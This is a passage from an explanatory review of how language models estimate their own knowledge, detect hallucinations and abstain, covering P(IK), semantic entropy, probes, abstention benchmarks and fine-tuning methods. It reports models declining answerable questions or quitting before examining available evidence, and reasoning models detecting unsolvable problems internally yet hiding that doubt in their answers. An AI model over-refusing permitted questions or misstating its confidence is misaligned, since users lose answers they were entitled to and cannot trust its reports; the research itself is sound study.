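The worst failure is high confidence in invented facts. Two annotators sorted 200 of the wrong answers in Kale's study by cause. Average confidence was highest for hallucinated facts, at 84% before answering and 76% after, and lowest for reasoning errors. Both averages for hallucinated facts exceed the 75% threshold that a penalty of 3 implies, so a system that applied the threshold to these percentages would have presented many of the hallucinations as facts.

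### Training a predictor of "I know"

A developer can also train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues called this predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. The trained model can therefore estimate the probability before it starts to answer.

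On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. When trained only on trivia, it carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. On the last-word task it gave low probabilities to almost everything, so a model relying on it would abstain too often. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC for last-word prediction to 0.85. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source relevant to the question, although the training questions had come without sources.

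It is unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. The predictor might learn which questions are hard for anyone rather than which ones this model can answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

The researcher Owain Evans suggested another odd case. If someone asks for any composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be high even if it does not know what a composite number is. This is the correct result for the threshold rule, because the rule depends only on the chance of being right.

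*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a P(IK) classifier on a 14-billion-parameter model to decide when the model should learn from its own answers and when it should learn from a weaker model's less reliable labels. A classifier trained on commonsense reading questions still helped on science questions, where accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 88.1% when the model always learned from the weaker model's labels.

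### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that knows an answer should give it every time, whereas guesses tend to vary. When repeatedly asked the same question about the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

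Their measure, which first appeared in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), has three steps. The system answers the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can check. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the formula, which needs only the text of the answers. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

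H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked where Oasis played its first gig. Seven answers name the Boardwalk in various wordings, two name the Haçienda and one names King Tut's. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all meant different things. Grouping by meaning matters because a method that counted each distinct wording separately could give 2.30 even if all ten answers were versions of "the Boardwalk".

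Semantic entropy does not directly estimate p. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.94, while a split of 7, 2 and 1 has an entropy of 0.80, although the leading answer has seven votes in both. To apply the threshold rule, a designer has to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy, using questions with known answers.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated over wordings instead of meanings. The models tested were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and all are now old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may have shrunk since.

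The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers by meaning can produce false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the system treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a method that reduces this computation by drawing more samples only until the estimate is good enough. But small samples can miss rare alternatives.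 If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all agree.

### Probes and signals for familiar names

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and predicts whether the answer will be right. Training it usually requires questions with known answers. Running it adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than its test questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which removes the need for known answers and replaces repeated sampling with a single reading of the activations.

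Interpretability researchers have looked for the signals that probes might be detecting. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost exclusively for known names and others that were active almost exclusively for unknown ones. For example, an "unknown" feature was active for "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

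These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined almost every question about unfamiliar names and even refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it slightly less likely to decline and led it to invent facts about a non-existent player. They had found the features in a version of the model without chat training, which suggests that chat training uses an existing signal.

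The model's statements about itself do not reliably reflect the signal. The smaller model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, even for unknown names. Another feature, measured just before the answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

Anthropic traced Claude's default of declining unfamiliar questions to a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to its Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), any user message appears to activate a group of "can't answer" features. If the message mentions something familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers. The model declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because nothing suppressed the group. Weakening the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model reply with words like "Underspecified"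 instead of "Basketball".

Hallucination can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known entity" features, Claude declined to answer. The mechanism seems not to distinguish recognising a name from knowing a particular fact about the person, though the first is only a rough guide to the second.

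The researchers concluded that this explanation covers only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and interventions had to be much stronger than the natural signals to have an interesting effect.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, they calculate a margin, which is the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer minus its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In one example, an unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, meaning that the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token.

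The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

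The models therefore contained the information but underused it. A small classifier that read these components separately decided correctly in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points more than the models' own margin, and cut needless abstention from 32% to 13%. The study covered only questions that could not be answered from the available information, so it is unclear how well the classifier would catch wrong answers to answerable questions.

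It is also unclear how these results fit with Anthropic's. In Claude, the tendency to decline seems to come first and knowledge then removes it, while in the smaller models the tendency to answer builds up first and doubt appears late. The difference could be due to the models, their training or the methods of analysis.

### What later training does to calibration

The first stage of training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so it tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities. Later training has a different objective. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, as one might expect when training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward.

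The researchers largely fixed this by raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes 76%. The same temperature worked for three different tests, so the training seemed to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature could not repair.

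Training a model to reason at length can make its expressions of doubt misleading. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with versions trained on examples of extended reasoning. The retrained versions produced more expressions of hesitation, self-questioning and correction, but these did not correspond to lower internal confidence.

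Training aimed directly at calibration has had better results. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the original model was confident in most of its wrong answers. After training, it stated much lower confidence when it was wrong, and its reasoning remained as accurate. The researchers concluded that the model already had the necessary signal and that training made it better at putting that signal into words, which agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found inside other models.

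The narrow range of stated percentages may limit this kind of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that reinforcement learning often relies on confidence values the model produces. If a model never states 30%, training can't reward it for doing so when 30% would be right.

### Unfamiliar questions and repeated errors

| Method | Extra cost per question | Unfamiliar questions | Errors the model repeats consistently |
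|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Doubt about facts mixes with doubt about wording | Usually missed |
| Stated confidence | One short query | Close to chance on local Marathi questions | Usually missed |
| P(IK) | Very little after training | Calibration often poor on new tasks | Detectable if training covered similar errors |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus comparisons | No training to go out of date | Missed |
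| Probes trained on correctness | Very little after training | Accuracy falls on new question sets | Detectable if training covered similar errors |

Unfamiliar content seems to harm calibration much more than an unfamiliar language does. When Kale translated the trivia questions into Marathi, calibration error before answering rose by only 1 point for GPT-5.4 and 5 points for Claude. On the local questions, it was more than 20 points higher than on English trivia for GPT-5.4 and more than 30 points higher for Claude. The local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways, so lack of local knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Still, confidence was least reliable where the models probably had the least information, which is where abstention matters most.

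Semantic entropy needs no training data, so it avoids the mismatch problem, but it is poor at recognising unanswerable questions. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, its average AUROC was only about 0.53, against 0.71 to 0.86 for three methods that trained classifiers on internal activity. The earlier result of 0.79 was for a different task, detecting wrong answers. A model may give the same invented answer ten times because it accepts a false premise, or decline ten times because it recognises the problem, and the entropy is 0 either way.

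Repeated sampling cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as naming a former office-holder in all ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot find these errors or common misconceptions the model learned from its training data.

Consistent errors can also develop within a single long answer. Once a model has written something false, the falsehood becomes part of the text it is continuing, and later fabrications may follow from it predictably. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When one unsupported claim directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28–34% lower than that of the claim that began the run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as the claims that began runs, so semantic entropy was weakest at detecting the most common kind of unsupported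 claim.

Whether a trained predictor can do better depends on its labels. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 30 times out of 30, P(IK) training labels it "I don't know" every time, and the predictor can learn to predict that the model doesn't know the answers to similar questions. A probe trained on semantic entropy would learn to predict high confidence on those questions, because 30 matching answers have zero semantic entropy.

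An answer key helps only if it is correct and covers the relevant kind of error, so catching some mistakes requires evidence from outside the model. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer weaker ones away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74%. The method requires running the stronger model alongside the weaker one, and it would not help with an election that took place after both models' training data ended. A search engine could supply the new office-holder's name, but the system would have to look it up even when it was already confident in its answer.

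## Testing models on questions that have no answer

Researchers can test whether a model abstains when it should by asking it questions that nobody can answer. Every model should decline such questions. With questions about ordinary facts, researchers would have to work out what each model knows, because different models know different facts.

Early tests of this kind were small. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included 23 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, and models of the time did barely better on them than random guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 3,369 questions.

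### How SelfAware works

The researchers began with 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently. The researchers kept the 1,032 questions, just over a third, that all three annotators considered unanswerable, then sorted a random 100 of these into five categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
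|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Imagination | 15% | What the fastest form of transport will be in 2050 |
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long John's earnings of $6 and $18 will last if he spends $3 or $5 a week |
| Philosophical | 23% | "How come god was born from nothingness?" |

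A model that always said "I do not know" would get full marks on a test made up only of these questions. Yin and colleagues therefore added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. They used SimCSE, a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, to pick the answerable questions closest to the unanswerable ones. Wikipedia contains the answers to all 2,337, so the researchers assumed the models had the necessary knowledge.

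The researchers also used SimCSE to mark the replies. They collected 16 reference sentences that express uncertainty, such as "The answer is unknown" and "It is difficult to predict", and compared short stretches of each reply with them. If any similarity score exceeded 0.75, they counted the reply as uncertain. In a check on 100 replies from one model, every reply that this method flagged was uncertain, but it missed 15% of the uncertain ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cut the misses to 10%, but about one in ten flags was then wrong.

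The final score is F1, which combines two measures. Treating "unanswerable" as the positive class, precision is the share of the model's uncertain replies that went to unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain reply. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that expressed uncertainty about every question would have 100% recall but only 31% precision, since 1,032 of the 3,369 questions are unanswerable. Its F1 would be 47%.

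Yin and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-3, its instruction-trained successor InstructGPT, GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMA and its derivatives Alpaca and Vicuna. They used three prompts, the first of which contained only the question. The second included a note that "The answer is unknown" was a suitable reply to an unanswerable question. The third included six worked examples, half of them with unanswerable questions.

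In the GPT-3 and InstructGPT series, larger models scored higher with all three prompts. Training models to follow instructions also helped. Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, scored higher than a LLaMA model with 65 billion. The largest GPT-3 model scored 27.96% higher with the worked examples than with the question alone.

GPT-4 had the highest score without worked examples, an F1 of 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions. Two volunteers who had 30 minutes to judge 100 questions averaged 84.93%.

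This comparison of GPT-4 with people may not be fair. The volunteers' precision and recall match a sample of 100 questions in which 69 were unanswerable, with one volunteer identifying 54 of those and the other 53. A 69% share of unanswerable questions is more than twice the share in the full dataset, and a high F1 is easier to get when unanswerable questions are common. Calling all 100 questions unanswerable would have given an F1 of 82%. If GPT-4's sample had the same mix as the full dataset, GPT-4 took a harder test than the volunteers.

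### Problems with the design

Some of the "unanswerable" questions deserve a substantive reply. One asks how long John's $24 will last if he spends $3 or $5 a week, and the answer is eight weeks or nearly five. Someone who asks about alien life would probably like to hear what astronomers have searched for and found. The scoring gives "The answer is unknown" the same credit as an informative explanation that includes those words. The volunteers treated more than a fifth of the unanswerable questions as answerable.

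Similarity is also a crude test of abstention. The reply "It is difficult to predict, but the fastest transport in 2050 will be trains in vacuum tubes" makes a firm prediction, but the method would probably count it as uncertain because it contains a reference sentence. A reply that disputes the premise of a question might resemble none of the 16 reference sentences. Yin and colleagues took these sentences from GPT-3 and InstructGPT replies and acknowledge that other models may express uncertainty differently. The prompt with instructions gives the model one of the reference sentences word for word, so some of the resulting improvement may be a change of phrasing.

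A model might score well just by recognising the style of the unanswerable questions. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on SelfAware using only which words each question contained. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Questions about the distant future or the nature of God use different vocabulary from trivia, even though the two sets of questions were matched by similarity.

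This problem gets worse as the dataset ages. The questions came from public websites, and the dataset has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on both the questions and their labels. A model could then decline a question because it has memorized the expected reply. Researchers still use SelfAware, for example to evaluate Abstain-R1, a model trained to abstain by reinforcement learning. *DECK* (2026), a study of types of hallucination, also uses it and searches the replies for phrases such as "I'm not sure". It includes 500 of the unanswerable questions but none of the answerable ones, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

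The most serious problem is that recognising a question nobody can answer is different from recognising a question you can't answer yourself. SelfAware's scoring treats "I do not know" as an error whenever the question is answerable, even if the model doesn't know the answer. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. Suppose a model with the same knowledge declined every unanswerable question and every answerable question it would have got wrong. Its abstentions would be perfect, but its F1 would be 61%, well below GPT-4's score.

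Wagner found that models also represent the two kinds of ignorance differently. The study tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and sorted SelfAware questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. The models usually gave higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their wrong ones, but they gave about the same probabilities to their answers to unanswerable questions as to their wrong answers. A classifier trained on these probabilities detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.67.

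A classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.97–0.99 on the same task, although the result for word choice suggests that much of this came from vocabulary. The classifier grouped questions the model would get wrong with those it would get right, since both are answerable. A system therefore needs two estimates, one of whether the question has an answer and one of whether its own answer is right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Wagner set limits on how often the system could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could give wrong answers. The system met both limits while giving 75% of its correct answers when each estimate had its own threshold, compared with 31% when it used a single confidence threshold.

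### Known-unknown questions

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid people to write new questions instead of collecting them from the web. Each writer received a category, wrote a question to fit it and explained why the answer was unknown. Three workers then voted on whether the category was right. The researchers matched the resulting 3,437 questions with 3,447 answerable ones from the same three collections that SelfAware uses. They called the dataset Known-Unknown Questions, or KUQ.

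KUQ shares some categories with SelfAware, such as questions about the future and matters of opinion. It also includes false assumptions ("Why is grass purple?"), counterfactuals (what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence) and ambiguous questions ("What is the exact weight of a watermelon?"). These extend the test beyond mysteries. The watermelon question, for example, has an answer once someone specifies which watermelon.

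GPT-4 had an F1 of 76.2% on KUQ, and GPT-3.5 had 74.7%. About half of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that expressed uncertainty every time would score about 67%. Meta's Llama 2 models without chat training scored below that, at 51–56%.

Training on KUQ raised the F1 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 54.5% to 78.8%. The same model's F1 on SelfAware also rose, from 46.9% to 73.9%. Models without chat training began to improve after about 256 training questions, and chat models after about 512. However, the trained models became slightly less accurate on answerable questions. The gain on SelfAware may also overstate how well the training generalises, because the answerable questions in both datasets come from the same collections and a model could learn to recognise their style.

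### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

By 2025 there were dozens of small datasets, each with its own way of detecting abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 and combined 17 with three of their own. The result, AbstentionBench, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent.

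The three new datasets contain unanswerable questions that look ordinary. To make them, the researchers copied mathematics and science problems that give background before asking a question, then deleted the background from the copies. A copy might ask only how many apples Maria has left. These questions are harder to recognise by their subject than SelfAware's, because the answerable version of each one asks the same question.

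A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. This should handle varied wording better than matching replies against 16 sentences, but its labels agreed with those of human annotators on only 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention is broad and includes partial answers and answers with caveats. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, because the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

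Recall varied from near-perfect on the BIG-Bench questions to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was consistently the best. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average, whereas results on SelfAware improved steadily with size. This may be because SelfAware has no questions with missing background. Size may still improve a model's internal signal of whether a question is answerable. In the model families that Nguyen and colleagues studied, this signal generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in larger models, just before they began to reply.

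Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, were on average 24% worse at abstaining. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where their training had concentrated and their accuracy had improved. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

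Kirichenko and colleagues also let s1.1 reason for between 512 and 4,096 tokens before forcing it to answer. Longer reasoning made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. They also tested the versions of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of training. Learning from examples and from preferences improved abstention in most situations, though not where context was missing. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite answers teaches models to give them even when the problem does not support one.

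The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to state this in their answers. A prompt describing when to abstain improved the results for both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision.

The evidence does not show that reasoning always harms abstention. The main comparison covered two open models from early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the way developers reward reasoning can change how it affects abstention.

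Like SelfAware, AbstentionBench also conflates the two kinds of ignorance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark's questions are labelled only as answerable or unanswerable. A model loses precision when it declines an answerable problem because it cannot solve it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks because their categories describe the question and are the same for every model, so they cannot explain why a particular model fails to answer.

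### False premises

Questions with false premises are a demanding test because they can look normal. Wagner used CREPE, a dataset of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Both kinds of question come from the same people and the same period, so word choice is a much weaker clue in CREPE (AUROC 0.59) than in SelfAware.

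The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless here, scoring 0.49–0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.64–0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth, which accepted nearly every question as sound. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.69–0.73, far below their near-perfect results on SelfAware.

When Wagner told the model to check every premise, it disputed sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when the internal classifier detected a problem tripled the precision of the challenges.

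A newer test, BullshitBench, uses deliberately nonsensical questions. Arena, which publishes the results, grades each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Across 88 model configurations, clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and Anthropic's models took the first 11 places. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, until the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted the nonsense at least half the time.

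The ranking measures how often models reject nonsense, so a model can rank high and still object needlessly to sensible questions. Results also depend on how obvious the nonsense is. Anthropic made its own false-premise test harder than earlier versions, and on it Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report about Mythos Preview.

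### Where current models stand

Recent models recognise most plainly unanswerable questions, but they often miss flaws in questions that look normal. Some of the newest models instead decline many questions they could answer.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from late 2025 on one dataset for each of AbstentionBench's six situations. The table gives their F1 scores as percentages.

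| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 93.9 | 93.6 | 84.4 |
| Unclear intent | 87.9 | 86.0 | 97.0 |
| Outdated information | 75.2 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| Missing context | 76.7 | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| False premise | 66.7 | 66.0 | 75.8 |
| Subjective question | 92.3 | 92.9 | 100.0 |

The high scores for unknown answers come from the BIG-Bench questions that nearly every model once failed. That set has only 23 unanswerable questions, so one mistake changes recall by more than 4 percentage points. The models still had difficulty with questions that lacked necessary context. On mathematics problems, all three models abstained only when the problem was flawed, but they answered 32–38% of the flawed problems as if nothing were wrong.

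The benchmark's labels may partly explain the low scores for outdated information. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the models they tested in 2025. A newer model may have learnt the new answer, and would then be right to give it. Gemini 3 abstained least on these questions, but it also had the highest accuracy of the three.

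Tests published in October and November 2026 use new questions and newer models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. It then replaced the correct choice with a wrong one, so abstaining became the only good response.

Abstention in this test depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. With the correct choice present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra abstained on almost none of the questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36–48% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct choice raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Even Astra, which abstained most often, chose a wrong answer about 26% of the time when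 the correct choice was missing.

*FinCutBench* (2026) tested models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance between January and September 2026. These questions have answers, but many concern events that a model's training data may not cover. GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer. When it could say "I don't know", it did so on 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 63.7% and got only 52.2% of the rest right.

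Whether Astra was too cautious depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would have earned 7.6 points per 100 questions, while its selective policy earned about 3.4. With a penalty of 3, answering everything would have lost about 85 points, while the selective policy still earned about 3.3. But Astra's 53.8% accuracy when answering everything was well above the 25% expected from chance, so it probably had useful information about many of the questions it declined.

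In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents use software tools to answer questions about four decades of satellite images. Twelve of the questions cannot be answered from the available evidence, and each model attempted each one three times. Ten models correctly abstained in at least 30 of these 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

Three of OpenAI's models also often abstained on answerable questions that asked the agents to recognise something in the images: GPT-6.1 Sol in 29.7% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 38.8% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%. They typically used tools two or three times before giving up, mostly without looking at an image, and five to ten times when they answered.

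Astra declined 25 of these recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. The evidence was available in those cases, but Astra usually stopped before examining it.

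## Teaching abstention with examples and rankings

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on questions paired with correct answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches the model to guess. A model acquires nearly all of its knowledge before fine-tuning, so when the fine-tuning data include a fact it lacks, it mostly learns to produce something that looks like an answer. Without examples that end in "I do not know", it has little chance to learn when to say it.

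Such examples are hard to write because the right reply depends on the model. A model should say who wrote *The Mill on the Floss* only if it knows, so developers first have to find out what their own model knows. Cheng and colleagues did this in January 2024 with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, and compared six ways of using the results.

### Building an "I don't know" dataset

Cheng and colleagues started with the 87,622 trivia questions in TriviaQA's training set, which come with reference answers. Llama 2 answered each question ten times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human markers about 90% of the time on this dataset.

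The researchers then compared the share of correct answers with a cut-off, the Ik ("I know") threshold. Questions at or above it counted as known, and their target reply was one of the model's own correct answers. The rest counted as unknown, and their target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge". This produced an "I don't know" (Idk) dataset specific to the model.

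Ten samples allow ten cut-offs, from 0.1 to 1.0. The main experiments used 1.0, which classified 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions as known and the rest as unknown.

The cut-off acts as the confidence threshold, so a cut-off of 0.5 suits a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and 0.9 suits a penalty of 9. No finite penalty justifies a cut-off of 1.0, because it requires certainty. With only ten samples, one wrong answer at that cut-off can also mark a question as unknown when the model nearly always gets it right.

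Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote *The Mill on the Floss*. Four answers say George Eliot, which is correct, three say Thomas Hardy, two say Elizabeth Gaskell and one says Charlotte Brontë. The share of correct answers is 0.4, so the question counts as unknown under the strict cut-off of 1.0, and the model learns to decline it. Under a lenient cut-off of 0.3, the question counts as known, and the model learns to reply "George Eliot".

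Either label can be right, depending on the penalty for an error. At 40% confidence, answering beats abstaining only if that penalty is below about 0.67, so the lenient label would suit a pub quiz and the strict one would suit a reference book.

### Six ways to use the dataset

The simplest variant is prompting, which involves no training. Each question follows an instruction to reply only "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer.

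Supervised fine-tuning makes the target replies more probable. The model learns by imitating one good reply per question and never sees a bad reply marked as bad.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adds that contrast. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the dataset, then sampled its replies to the questions in the other half and paired them. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. For the George Eliot question, "I don't know" would rank above "Thomas Hardy" under the strict cut-off, while "George Eliot" would rank above "I don't know" under the lenient one. Training then made the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other.

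The researchers mixed in a little supervised fine-tuning because the model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal sentence. Without it, the model scored 66.14% on their main measure instead of 77.89%. The scoring program searched for that exact sentence, so some of the gap may come from how the model worded its refusals rather than how well it judged when to refuse.

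Best-of-n selection uses a reward model, a second model that learns from such pairs to score replies. The fine-tuned model writes ten replies to a question, and the system shows the one with the highest score. This takes about ten times as much computation per question.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead uses the reward model during training. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

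The last variant, which Cheng and colleagues call hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR), puts the cut-off into the prompt. They combined the datasets for all ten cut-offs and added one in which every reply was a refusal. Before each question they wrote a "confidence level", equal to 1.1 minus the cut-off, and then fine-tuned the model on the result. A user can make the model cautious with a level of 0.1 or bold with a level of 1.0, without retraining it.

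### What the training achieved

Cheng and colleagues report three rates, each as a share of all questions. The IK-IK rate ("I know what I know") is the share that the model answers correctly. The IK-IDK rate ("I know what I don't know") is the share of questions listed as unknown in the dataset that the model also declines to answer, again out of all questions. The TRUTHFUL rate is the sum of the two. Wrong answers and refusals of known questions make up the rest.

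They tested the models on TriviaQA and on two collections absent from the training data. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and only 24.65% of its questions were known to the original model. ALCUNA contains questions about invented entities, so the model should decline all of them. The last row of the table gives the scores a model would get by declining every question.

| Method | TRUTHFUL, TriviaQA | TRUTHFUL, Natural Questions | IK-IK, TriviaQA | IK-IK, Natural Questions | IK-IDK, TriviaQA | IK-IDK, Natural Questions | IK-IDK, ALCUNA |
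|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 66.93 | 61.47 | 37.36 | 19.75 | 29.58 | 41.72 | 91.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.75 | 69.92 | 28.57 | 15.93 | 46.19 | 53.99 | 98.01 |
| DPO | 77.89 | 66.51 | 39.30 | 20.91 | 38.59 | 45.60 | 98.08 |
| Best of ten | 78.96 | 67.95 | 38.37 | 20.55 | 40.59 | 47.40 | 98.32 |
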